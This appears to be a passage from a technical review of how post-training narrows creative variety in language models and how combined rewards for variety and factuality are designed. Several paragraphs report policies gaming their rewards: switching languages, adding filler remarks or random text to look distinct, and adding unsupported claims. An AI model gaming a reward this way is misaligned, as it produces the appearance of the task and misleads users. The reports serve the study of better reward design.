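In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo, a 32-billion-parameter model, at four successive stages of training: after pretraining, after fine-tuning on example answers, after DPO, and after RLVR (reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify). They cut off human stories at four points and had the model from each stage write the rest five times. The table gives results for 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*. Unevenness measures how much the jumps in meaning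 between neighbouring sentences vary in size, so it is high for a story that stays on one subject and then moves abruptly to another.

| | Human | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic jumps | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Variance in style across stories (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Sentences expressing conflict | 20% | 47% | – | – | 7.5% |
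| Sentences expressing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | – | – | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | – | – | 45% |

Style variance fell most during fine-tuning, but the pretrained model was six times as varied as the human authors, and the prompt format also changed at that step. For a user who wants several drafts, the style variance among the five continuations of a single opening is more relevant. It fell by 17% with fine-tuning, then by about half with DPO, and changed little with RLVR.

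Li, Zhu and colleagues argue that this is not just good editing, partly because the final model's emotions are further from the human level than the pretrained model's were, but their figures don't show that. Conflict was 27 points above the human level in the pretrained model and 12.5 points below it in the final one, and neutral sentences were 16 points off in both. The final model is too muted, but only its style moved further from that of the human authors. The researchers make no claim about whether readers find the stories worse.

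Poems show a similar pattern in a different model. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the answers to one prompt differ in meaning. The score was 45.4% for a pretrained 70-billion-parameter model, 20.8% after fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. Each stage removed about half of the remaining variety, so preference training is only part of the cause. But fine-tuning does not have to reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models can be more or less varied than the texts they are meant to match, and that fine-tuning can bring them closer in both cases.

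The loss is easy to see in responses to short, open requests. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four small models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using prompts such as "Write a story". Of these stories, 88.3% contain at least one of the same eleven words. "Lighthouse" appears in 51%, "keeper" in 48% and the name "Elias" in 26.5%. "Elias" is about 900 times as frequent in the stories as in contemporary English novels.

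Hamilton and Mimno searched OLMo 3's public training data for the source. The eleven words are rare in the pretraining text, but they appear in 3.0% of the stories used for fine-tuning, 8.0% of those used for DPO and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. They conclude that small preference datasets can have a disproportionate influence.

That is plausible, but the counts don't establish it. Over two thirds of the matching stories are in the fine-tuning data, and for preference pairs the researchers counted only the chosen answers. If the rejected answers mention lighthouses just as often, the labels don't reward the policy for mentioning them. Hamilton and Mimno also suggest, but didn't test, that training may steer models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content common in the other stories, which would leave lighthouses as a safe choice.

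In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, Sui (2026) measured predictability within a story. Each of 28 open models received a professional story up to some point and wrote the next sentence. The same model then calculated how improbable its own sentence and the author's were. The author's sentences were 2.0 to 3.9 times as surprising as the model's.

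Some of that gap is inevitable, because a model's own samples tend to be probable under that model. Pretrained models already show a ratio of 2.1 to 2.3. Post-training often, but not always, makes fiction more predictable. After instruction tuning, the ratio rose to 3.9 in one Gemma model but fell slightly in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small. Sui's main measure corrects for self-scoring by comparing each sentence's probability with and without the preceding story. By that measure, the gap widened in seven of eleven models on the *New Yorker* stories.

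Sui's results also give a reason not to reward surprise by itself. Surprise had a correlation of only 0.07 to 0.11 with a reward model's quality scores, and in about a third of cases quality peaked at a high but not extreme level of surprise. Sui attributes part of the gap to training against hallucination. That explanation would fit the overlap Glazer and colleagues found inside models, but Sui did not measure factual accuracy.

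### How a taste for the familiar sharpens the output

Zhang and colleagues propose a cause in the preference data. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so an answer can win a comparison by being typical. They represent typicality by the answer's log probability under the starting model and add it to the reward:

$$r(x,y) = u(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

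Here $u$ is the answer's real value and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the exact solution for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{u(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\beta}\right) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{u(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The bias raises the starting probabilities to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$. Suppose the starting model writes about snow, a flood or a fire with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and all three make equally good stories. If $\alpha = 2\beta$, the exponent is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing by their sum gives 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. Stories about a fire therefore drop from one in five to one in twenty.

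This also shows how a rare theme could become dominant with only a small lead over each of the others. If lighthouse stories make up 3% of a model's output and 97 other themes make up 1% each, an exponent of 3 raises the lighthouse share to 22% and an exponent of 5 raises it to 71%.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers with the same correctness rating and checked whether the more probable answer was rated more helpful. It tended to be, with an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which pretrained model supplied the probabilities. But equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, so part of this preference may be for better writing.

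The estimates also don't imply an exponent near 3, because Zhang and colleagues fitted them to log-likelihood per token, whereas the derivation uses the log probability of the whole answer. If the per-token figure is an average, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 shrinks to about 0.003 for a 200-token answer, and the exponent at $\beta = 0.1$ is 1.03. Even with this exponent, if two 200-token answers are equally good but the tokens of one average 0.5 higher in log-likelihood, its probability relative to the other increases by a factor of 17. The experiment supports the direction of the effect, but the size of the effect depends on answer length and $\beta$.

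More comparisons wouldn't remove the bias, because even a perfectly fitted reward model would reproduce the raters' taste, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes.

Prompting can recover some of the lost variety. In Verbalized Sampling, the user asks the model for five answers and their probabilities. With this prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model's score for varied poems stayed near 30% after every stage of training, so DPO had made the other poems less likely without erasing them. Human ratings of variety, on a scale from 1 to 4, also rose from 2.74 to 3.06 for stories and from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes.

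The benefit may not come from asking for probabilities. A plain request for five jokes scored 2.93, though for stories it scored only 2.76. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared prompts that asked for up to 1,000 answers to simple questions. When the prompt also asked for probabilities, the share of valid answers covered fell by up to about six points in some cases and rose by up to about seven in others. A developer should try a plain request for several answers first, because a new reward is worth the expense only if it does better.

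### Choosing and weighting preference pairs

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO; Lanchantin et al.) keeps the DPO loss but changes which answers it is trained on. For each prompt, the policy generates a pool of answers and a reward model scores them. A threshold $\rho$ defines a top group and a bottom group within the range of scores. The chosen answer is the rarest one in the top group, and the rejected answer is the most common one in the bottom group.

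Suppose ten stories about Lovelace score between 2.0 and 7.0. With $\rho = 30\%$, each group covers 1.5 points, so stories that score at least 5.5 can be chosen and those that score at most 3.5 can be rejected. Ordinary DPO on the best and worst answers would pair the 7.0 with the 2.0. DivPO might instead choose a 5.6 with an unusual narrator, the brass wheel, and reject a 3.1 that includes snow, a common detail in the stories. DivPO can measure rarity by an answer's probability under the policy, by how infrequent its words are, or by a language model's judgment of which answer stands out.

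In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct invented people, giving each a first name, a birthplace and a job. The table shows the number of different values divided by the number of valid answers, averaged over the three attributes. "Online" means the policy kept generating new answers during training.

| Training | Different values |
|---|---|
| None | 24.1% |
| DPO, online | 8.5% |
| DivPO, online, by word frequency | 54.1% |

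Quality scores were nearly the same in all three cases. In a harder test, the model listed five words that might appear in a story with a given title. DivPO with $\rho = 30\%$ produced 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, but its quality score was 6.4% lower.

Gains on full stories were smaller. The number of distinct words rose from 708 with DPO to 814 with DivPO, and the quality score fell from 0.164 to 0.160. The trained model supplied only the five seed words, and the original Llama model wrote a paragraph around them. This shows that more varied seed words lead to a more varied vocabulary, but not that DivPO makes a model's own plots more varied.

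Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, keep the pairs and change how much each one counts. They multiply the DPO loss for each pair by a weight:

$$w = \lambda_d\,\delta + \lambda_n\,\nu + \lambda_s\,\xi + \lambda_q\,\gamma$$

All four scores describe the chosen answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the $\lambda$ values set their importance:

| Score | Calculation |
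|---|---|
| Diversity $\delta$ | Average distance in meaning from the other preferred answers to the prompt |
| Novelty $\nu$ | Difference between how widely the answer's words are spread in meaning and the same figure for the preferred answers together |
| Surprise $\xi$ | How improbable the answer is under another language model |
| Quality $\gamma$ | Score from a general reward model |

A pair with a weight of 0.9 affects training three times as much as one with a weight of 0.3, but raters still decide which answer the policy moves toward. Gibberish, though very surprising, therefore gains nothing unless raters preferred it. The novelty score is less reliable because it uses the absolute difference, so an answer with an unusually narrow range of words also counts as novel.

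The training pairs came from people's answers to psychological tests of creativity, which human raters had scored. Plain DPO on this data already made an 8-billion-parameter model's output more novel, varied and surprising than GPT-4o's, so the data account for much of the improvement. Adding the weights raised these measures further. Adding the quality score improved quality but reduced the gains on the other measures.

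Ismayilzada and colleagues found that participants who compared sentence completions preferred the version of their model weighted by novelty, diversity and surprise to every baseline. However, the study had 320 comparisons across four baselines and five of the team's own models, or about 16 per pairing. The researchers also noticed more unsafe and toxic answers, even to prompts that didn't invite them, which may be partly because their dataset includes tests of malevolent creativity.

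### Multiplying quality by distinctness

Because GRPO scores answers in groups, developers can also reward an answer for differing from the rest of its group. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* with a method called DARLING. A classifier trained on human labels decides whether two answers are equivalent in meaning. The distinctness $d_i$ of an answer is the share of the other answers in its group that are not equivalent to it, and the reward is

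$$R_i = r(x,y_i) \times d_i$$

If six of eight stories about Lovelace are the snow story and the other two are each unlike any other, the snow stories have a distinctness of 2/7 and the others have 1. Multiplying protects quality better than adding, at least when both scores run from 0 to 1:

| Answer | Quality | Distinctness | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor but unusual | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
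| Good but common | 0.8 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.20 |

This protection weakens as the policy's answers become more repetitive, because a worse unusual answer can then get the highest reward. If seven of eight answers are equivalent and each has a quality of 0.8, the product of quality and novelty is only 0.11 for each of them, so a single unusual answer with a quality of 0.12 gets a higher reward.

Multiplication also requires a meaningful zero, which a Bradley–Terry reward doesn't have. Adding 1 to both quality scores in the table doesn't change how the answers compare in quality, but it changes the products to 1.10 and 0.45, which reverses their order. If an answer's reward is negative, greater distinctness lowers the product. A developer who multiplies the scores therefore has to rescale quality first, so that zero means a worthless answer.

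Li, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. The measures are the AlpacaEval win rate for general answers, an Elo rating for creative writing, and the number of distinct answers a model gives to one prompt.

| Training | AlpacaEval | Creative writing | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| GRPO, quality only | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
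| DivPO | 43.5% | 639 | 4.34 |
| Quality plus distinctness | 53.2% | – | 5.23 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |

Training on quality alone removed more than half of the distinct answers. DARLING restored them and also improved quality. A 70-billion-parameter model gave 2.95 distinct answers before training, 2.31 after GRPO on quality alone, and 4.26 after DARLING.

The comparison with GRPO isn't quite fair, because DARLING also drops the division by the standard deviation, which amplifies noise. Dropping it from plain GRPO raised the AlpacaEval score by 3.8 points, more than half of the 6.4-point gap between the two methods, but added only 0.2 distinct answers. The gain in variety therefore comes from the new reward. The two changes also work well together, since DARLING with the division produced only 3.35 distinct answers.

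Li, Zhang and colleagues found that adding the two scores worked nearly as well as multiplying them, once both had the same average and spread. When distinctness dominates the sum, a poor but unusual answer like the one in the example can score highly, but standardizing the scores and choosing the weights carefully can prevent this. The researchers prefer multiplication mainly because it needs neither step.

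The measure of distinctness made more difference. Replacing the classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appear in no other answer reduced the number of distinct answers from 5.49 to 3.59, while the quality scores stayed about the same. On maths problems, the policy learned to raise this count by switching languages or adding remarks about how hard the problem was.

### Scoring the whole group

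Measuring variety by the average distance between pairs of answers can miss repetition. Suppose a set of four stories contains two copies each of two stories that have nothing in common. If distance is one minus cosine similarity, the average distance is 0.67. Four different stories that each have a similarity of 0.4 to the others average only 0.6, so the set with repeated stories scores higher.

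*Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a determinant instead. Its method, DQO, represents the meaning of each of the $k$ answers as a vector and puts the similarities between these vectors in a matrix $L$. The determinant of $L$ is the squared volume of the shape the vectors span. Two identical answers make that shape flat, so the determinant is zero. The two duplicated stories get 0, and the four separate ones get 0.48.

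The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which would wreck training, so DQO adds the identity matrix $I$ and maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(x,y_i) + \alpha \log\det(L + I)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the weight of variety. In the example, the logarithms become 2.20 for the duplicated stories and 2.57 for the separate ones, so the separate stories still score higher. DQO credits each answer with the amount the logarithm would fall if that answer were missing, so an answer that repeats another gets little credit.

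Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues illustrated the difference by asking models for travel recommendations. A model trained only on quality kept recommending the same city. Rewarding average distance produced answers that mostly named two cities, as the argument predicts, and rewarding the determinant produced the widest range of answers.

They also tested general instructions and grade-school maths, using a reward model to score the answers to the instructions. The last two columns give the average score of one answer and the score of the best of ten.

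| Task and training | Distinct four-word sequences | One answer | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, quality only | 0.64 | 5.65 | 8.39 |
| Instructions, DQO | 0.69 | 5.92 | 8.74 |
| Maths, quality only | 0.32 | 76.8 | 87.9 |
| Maths, DQO | 0.42 | 76.3 | 91.2 |

These gains are modest, and raising $\alpha$ further can reduce quality. On the instructions, doubling $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 raised the share of distinct sequences to 0.82 but lowered the score of a single answer to 5.42, below that of the model trained only on quality.

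DQO was also easy to exploit when the reward checked only the final answer to a maths problem. The policy wrote the correct answer, then added random text to make its responses differ. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues switched to a reward model that scores the whole response. A factuality reward that only counts errors could have the same weakness, because a policy could add filler to the end of a biography without adding errors.

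### Rewarding variety only above a threshold

A threshold can prevent a policy from earning anything for being different until its answer is good enough. In *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), the method MODA sets this threshold separately for each prompt, based on a frozen copy of the reference model. A simple gate of this kind is

$$R = q + \lambda\, d \cdot \mathbb{1}[q > \tau(x)]$$

where $q$ is quality, $d$ is distinctness and $\tau(x)$ is the threshold for the prompt. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$, the poor but unusual answer gets 0.1 and the good but common one gets 1.05. Unlike a product, the gate still excludes the poor answer when seven of eight good answers are the same. But an unusual answer with a quality of 0.51 would get 1.51, so the policy has a reason to settle just above the threshold.

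MODA also trains the policy with numbered mode tokens, input markers that have no meaning at first. The policy learns to write differently for each number, so a user who wants ten different drafts can request each one under its own number instead of relying on random sampling to vary them. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports 29.1% more diversity than the base model and a 22.4% improvement on general capability tasks.

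MODA doesn't win everywhere, though. These are results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on PreScience, a test of scientific ideas, with its reasoning mode switched off:

| Training | Diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 | 4.25 |
| DARLING, mixed data | 0.541 | 2.33 |
| DARLING, WildChat data | 0.192 | 4.03 |
| DivPO | 0.233 | 3.96 |
| MODA | 0.176 | 3.96 |

DivPO matched MODA's quality with more diversity. In the first DARLING result, diversity more than tripled but quality fell by almost half, so multiplying by quality doesn't guarantee quality. The second result used the same method with different training data, and quality didn't collapse. Developers therefore have to monitor both scores during training rather than rely on the formula alone.

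### What happens to factual accuracy

The main experiments on DivPO, Creative Preference Optimization, DARLING and DQO did not measure whether the models' statements about the world were true. The closest evidence comes from maths, where models trained with DARLING solved more competition problems than models trained with GRPO. On a single try, the share solved was 3.5 points higher for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points higher for a 14-billion-parameter one. With 128 tries, the gains were 7.6 and 10.2 points. Rewarding different solutions therefore doesn't have to produce more wrong ones, but in these experiments a program checked every answer, and wrong answers earned no reward, however unusual they were.

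Zhang and colleagues found that Verbalized Sampling gave more varied answers to questions with at least 20 right answers, such as naming a US state, and that nearly all of those answers were still correct. They also report no loss of factual accuracy on a test of commonsense reasoning. However, these tests cover easy facts and the method changes only the prompt, so the results are weak evidence about how training a policy for variety would affect correctness.

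The danger is greatest when a question has one right answer and a general reward model gives the quality score. Suppose seven of eight answers correctly say that Lovelace met Babbage in 1833 and one says 1834. The reward model gives each correct answer 0.9 and the fluent wrong one 0.6. Multiplying these scores by distinctness reduces each correct answer's reward to 0.13 but leaves the wrong one's at 0.6, so training makes the error more likely. If a fact checker gave the wrong answer a quality score of zero, its reward would also be zero.

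Li, Zhang and colleagues applied their reward to every prompt in a sample of real conversations. One of their examples suggests that rewarding variety can also lead a model to make more unsupported claims. When asked for a single shop to try first for a leather wallet, the original model answered "Amazon" four times. The trained model named three different shops and added claims about warranties, tanning methods and customer reviews, which the user had not asked for. The trained model's answers are more varied, but they also contain many more statements that could be false, and the reward model had no evidence to check them against. A developer can test for this by counting the unsupported claims per answer, and their share of all claims, before and after training for variety.

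## Combining the rewards into one training signal

GRPO needs a single reward for each answer, but the developer now has at least two scores, one for factual accuracy and one for creative quality. Scalarization turns them into one number. The most common rule is a weighted sum, in which $w$ is the weight on factuality:

$$R(x,y) = w\, r_{\text{fact}}(x,y) + (1-w)\, r_{\text{creat}}(x,y), \qquad 0 \le w \le 1$$

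With this rule, enough creativity can make up for any number of errors. Taking the lower of the two scores prevents that:

$$R(x,y) = \min\{r_{\text{fact}}(x,y),\; r_{\text{creat}}(x,y)\}$$

The developer can also maximize one score and set a floor $b$ on the other:

$$\max\; r_{\text{creat}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad r_{\text{fact}} \ge b$$

Or the weight can depend on the prompt, so that $w(x)$ is high for a biography and low for a short story.

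### Why no weights select the balanced model

Suppose three trained models, A, B and C, have average factuality and creativity scores of (0.9, 0.2), (0.55, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.9). One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every target and better on at least one. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses this standard definition. None of the three models dominates another, so among these three, all lie on the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no target can improve without a loss on another.

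A developer who wants a balanced model might expect some middle weight to select B, but none does. The weighted sums are $0.2 + 0.7w$ for A, $0.5 + 0.05w$ for B and $0.9 - 0.6w$ for C. B beats A only if $w$ is below 0.46, and it beats C only if $w$ is above 0.62. Other rules do select it:

| Rule | A | B | C | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, $w = 0.5$ | 0.550 | 0.525 | 0.600 | C |
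| Weighted sum, $w = 0.7$ | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.480 | A |
| Minimum | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 | B |
| Square root of the product | 0.424 | 0.524 | 0.520 | B |
| Creativity, with factuality of at least 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.500 | Excluded | B |

The weighted sum rejects B because B lies below the straight line between A and C. Answering with A half the time and C the other half gives average scores of (0.6, 0.55), which are better than B's on both targets. B is therefore the worse choice if only the averages matter, but a reader sees one answer at a time, and every answer from the mixture is weak on one of the targets.

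The developer therefore has to decide whether to apply the minimum to average scores or to each answer's scores. If each model's answers all score the same as its average, B gets 0.5 either way. The half-and-half mixture beats B with 0.55 when the minimum applies to averages, but loses with 0.25 when it applies to each answer.

Like multiplication, the minimum depends on where each score has its zero, which is arbitrary for Bradley–Terry rewards. Adding 0.5 to every creativity score changes the minimums to 0.7 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.3 for C, which makes A the winner. Such a shift doesn't affect the ranking under a weighted sum, because it changes every total by the same amount. Improving the higher of the two scores also leaves the minimum unchanged, so training doesn't reward it. And the minimum makes no sense for pure fiction, because a fact checker counts fiction as error.

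In practice, the choice of combination rule may matter less than this example suggests. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) introduced MORLAIF, which uses comparisons from GPT-3.5-Turbo to train a separate preference model for each of twelve principles, such as factuality, relevance and conciseness. Williams tested seven rules for combining the scores, including a weighted sum, the minimum, the median and a product. All seven produced better policies than a single preference model did, but the differences between the rules were indistinguishable from noise.

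Different rules can favor different responses only when the scores do, though, and some of Williams's principles correlate fairly strongly. The comparison of rules also used GPT-2-medium, a small model from 2019, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. It shows that the choice of rule can make little difference when the targets mostly agree, but it is weak evidence about targets that conflict as much as those in the example.

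Williams's experiment also gives developers a reason to check the fitted weights. A regression on human preferences gave a negative weight to the model that scored answers for *avoiding* sycophancy, because the answers people preferred were more sycophantic. With separate scores, a developer can correct that weight by hand without collecting new labels.

### Letting the prompt set the weights

A developer who can tell requests for facts from requests for fiction can use a policy that behaves like A on factual prompts and like C on stories, instead of choosing one of the three models. This policy scores 0.9 on the quality that matters for each kind of prompt. Sorting mistakes lower these scores slightly. If one factual prompt in ten goes to C, average factuality across all factual prompts falls from 0.9 to 0.84.

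FLAME makes a hard split of this kind between fact-seeking prompts and the rest. As Amatya and colleagues describe it, during supervised fine-tuning the model learns from its own answers to fact-based instructions, because training on facts it doesn't know could teach it to hallucinate. It learns from human answers to the other instructions. The DPO stage ranks answers to fact-based instructions by factual precision and other answers by a reward for following instructions.

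FLAME reported that this did not reduce helpfulness, with a win rate of 51.2% against a model that had the same training without the factuality steps. Amatya and colleagues got 37.7%, but they had to use different reward models and a different judge, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a loss would be unsurprising, since rewarding precision alone also lowered the win rate for Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. Sorting the prompts keeps the factuality reward from being applied to fiction but doesn't improve that reward on factual requests.

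Weights can also vary continuously. An early example is ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built from an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They froze that model and added a layer that predicts 19 separate ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small gating network then reads the prompt and outputs weights $g_i(x)$ that are never negative and sum to one:

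$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big(r_i(x,y) - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}(x,y)\big)$$

The subtracted term corrects for length, because most of the ratings rose with verbosity and any weighted sum of them would have favoured long answers. Wang, Xiong and colleagues chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected rating no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference dataset. The gating network learned its weights from ordinary preference pairs, using the Bradley–Terry loss.

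ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better of two answers. The Bradley–Terry model it was built on scored 83.6. The gain was larger on difficult chat prompts, from 65.1 to 76.8. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the gating network from that of the 19 ratings or the length correction. RewardBench also mainly covers chat, safety and reasoning rather than fiction.

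*Preference Orchestrator* gets its weights from the scores of preferred answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, reason that people prefer an answer because it balances the targets well for that prompt. They score each preferred answer $y^+$ with all $K$ reward models and turn the scores into target weights:

$$w_k^* = \frac{e^{\,r_k(x,y^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\,r_j(x,y^+)/\tau}}$$

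Here $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the highest score. A small network learns to predict these weights from the prompt alone, and the policy trains on the weighted sum. Compared with fixed equal weights, the predicted weights raised the win rate from 41.4% to 47.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 44.2% to 63.5% on Arena-Hard, a harder set of user requests. The four rewards measured instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, so the experiment didn't test creativity.

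The formula has the same problem with scales as the minimum. If a preferred biography scores 2.0 for factuality and 0.5 for creativity, then with $\tau = 1$ factuality gets 82% of the weight. Adding 1 to every creativity score changes no preference but lowers that share to 62%. A high score for a quality also doesn't show that it mattered to the rater, because the rejected answer may have scored just as high. Using the difference between the two answers' scores would fix both problems.

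Liu, Xu and colleagues also offer a theorem to show that adaptive weights are better. As printed, it gives only a lower bound on how far each policy falls short of the best one. The bound for adaptive weights shrinks as the training data grow, but this doesn't prove that the shortfall itself shrinks.

### Requests that need accuracy and invention together

Sorting prompts into factual and creative ones fails when a request needs both qualities, as historical fiction does. A reader of a novel about Lovelace accepts invented dialogue but may object if she meets Babbage in the wrong decade. If a classifier labels the request for such a novel as factual, the checker penalizes the dialogue, but if the label is fiction, the date goes unchecked.

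A popular science article about the Analytical Engine has to be accurate throughout and still explain the machine in a fresh way. Hypothesis generation is harder, because a new hypothesis has no supporting evidence yet, and a checker that marks unsupported claims as false will penalize the ideas the user wants. The known facts that motivate the hypothesis still have to be correct.

For such requests, A scores 0.2 on creativity and C scores 0.3 on factuality, so B may be the best of the three models. Prompt-dependent weights don't help find B, because the reward for any single prompt is still a weighted sum. It is probably better to change what the factuality score covers. The checker could examine only the statements that the text presents as fact, such as the date in the novel or the background to the hypothesis, and leave the rest to the creativity score. The developer can then apply a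 minimum or a floor to two scores that both make sense for the request.

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) uses such floors in its method, MOPO, which maximizes a primary target while keeping the others above thresholds. MOPO learns directly from preference pairs, without first fitting a reward model. In a small illustrative problem, it came close to the Pareto front, while existing methods that merge the targets did not. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, presents MOPO as an iterative algorithm with closed-form updates. The larger tests used assistant dialogues and summaries of Reddit posts, with targets such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour.

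A floor is easier to explain than a weight, because an editor can say that at least 95% of the checkable claims must be right but would struggle to say how many errors a fresh metaphor is worth. However, a policy can meet a floor on average factuality while many of its answers are inaccurate. With a floor of 0.5, a policy that writes like A a third of the time and like C otherwise meets the requirement exactly, and its average creativity is 0.67, but two thirds of its popular science articles have a factuality of only 0.3. If every article has to be accurate, the floor has to apply to each answer instead of the average.

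RLMR applies a rule to each answer inside GRPO. It was designed for creative writing with conditions, such as a word limit or a required opening letter. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLMR*, score each answer's writing with a Bradley–Terry model, while a second model checks whether the answer meets every condition. They then subtract a penalty $\delta$ from every answer that fails the check, just large enough to push it below the group's average:

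$$\delta \ge \frac{n\, r_{\max}^{\text{fail}} + n\gamma - \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i}{n-k}$$

In this formula, $n$ is the size of the group, $k$ is the number of failing answers, $r_{\max}^{\text{fail}}$ is the highest score among them, and $\gamma$ is how far below the new average that score must fall. Suppose three answers score 8, 8 and 3 for writing, and one of the answers that scored 8 breaks a condition. With $\gamma = 1$, the penalty is $(24 + 3 - 19)/2 = 4$, so that answer drops to 4. The new average is 5, and only the answer that is both well written and valid gets a positive advantage.

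A fixed weight can't guarantee this, because a very well-written answer can still score above the average despite its penalty. The results are for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The linear average puts both scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and weights them equally. WritingBench measures writing quality, and the last two columns show how well answers follow instructions.

| Training reward | WritingBench | ComplexBench | IFEval |
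|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Writing quality only | 7.05 | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Conditions only | 5.73 | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Linear average | 7.13 | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 79.0% | 86.7% |

Training on a single reward damaged the quality that reward left out. RLMR's gain over the linear average comes from both the penalty and filtering, which discards groups in which all answers score very high, all score very low, or all fail the check. Without the filtering, RLMR scored 7.34 on WritingBench, not far above the linear average's 7.13, though it stayed well ahead on ComplexBench and IFEval. In human comparisons on 200 prompts, RLMR beat the linear average 33.5% of the time, and the rest were ties or losses.

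RLMR would need changes before it could enforce factual accuracy in long answers. If each answer makes 40 claims, each with a 95% chance of passing, and an answer passes only when all its claims do, about a third of groups of eight answers would have no passing answer. RLMR would discard those groups. Letting answers pass when at least 95% of their claims are supported would leave more groups for training.

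### Equal weights and unequal influence

A weighted sum can balance the rewards very differently from what its weights suggest. If one reward varies widely within a GRPO group and another hardly varies, the first determines nearly all of the ranking.

Suppose the policy writes four drafts of an article about Lovelace, and the developer gives both scores equal weight:

| Draft | Factuality | Creativity | Advantage from the sum | Advantage after separate normalization |
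|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 1.31 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.52 | −0.53 | −0.89 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.56 | −1.31 | 0.00 |

Factuality varies ten times as much as creativity here, so the sum ranks the drafts by factuality alone. The least creative draft gets the largest positive advantage, and the most creative the largest negative one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this problem advantage collapse.

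A method called GDPO normalizes each reward within the group before adding them. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, compute the advantage of answer $i$ as

$$A_i = \sum_{k} w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

and then rescale the advantages across the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the training steps larger. In the table, the second draft now comes first because it is above average on both scores. The first and fourth drafts cancel out, since each is as far above average on one score as it is below on the other.

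Liu, Dong and colleagues give another reason to normalize each reward separately. Suppose two groups each contain two answers, scored by two pass-or-fail tests. In both groups, the worse answer passes neither test. The better answer passes one test in the first group and both in the second. Ordinary GRPO gives the same advantages in both groups because it divides by the spread of the total rewards. GDPO gives advantages twice as large in the second group.

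They tested this on tasks where a model has to call external tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Across five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy, compared with 30.2% for GRPO, and formatted 80.7% of answers correctly, compared with 76.3%. Dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation had helped in the variety experiments, but here the model trained without it never learned the format. The wider range of the correctness reward may be part of the reason, although ordinary GRPO learned the format with the same two ranges.

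*BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves that summing rewards before normalizing gives answers with the same total the same advantage, even when their individual rewards differ. Normalizing each reward separately can distinguish those answers, but the result is still a weighted sum within each group, with weights $w_k/\text{std}(r_k)$. If models A, B and C were three answers in one group, GDPO with equal weights would still rank B last.

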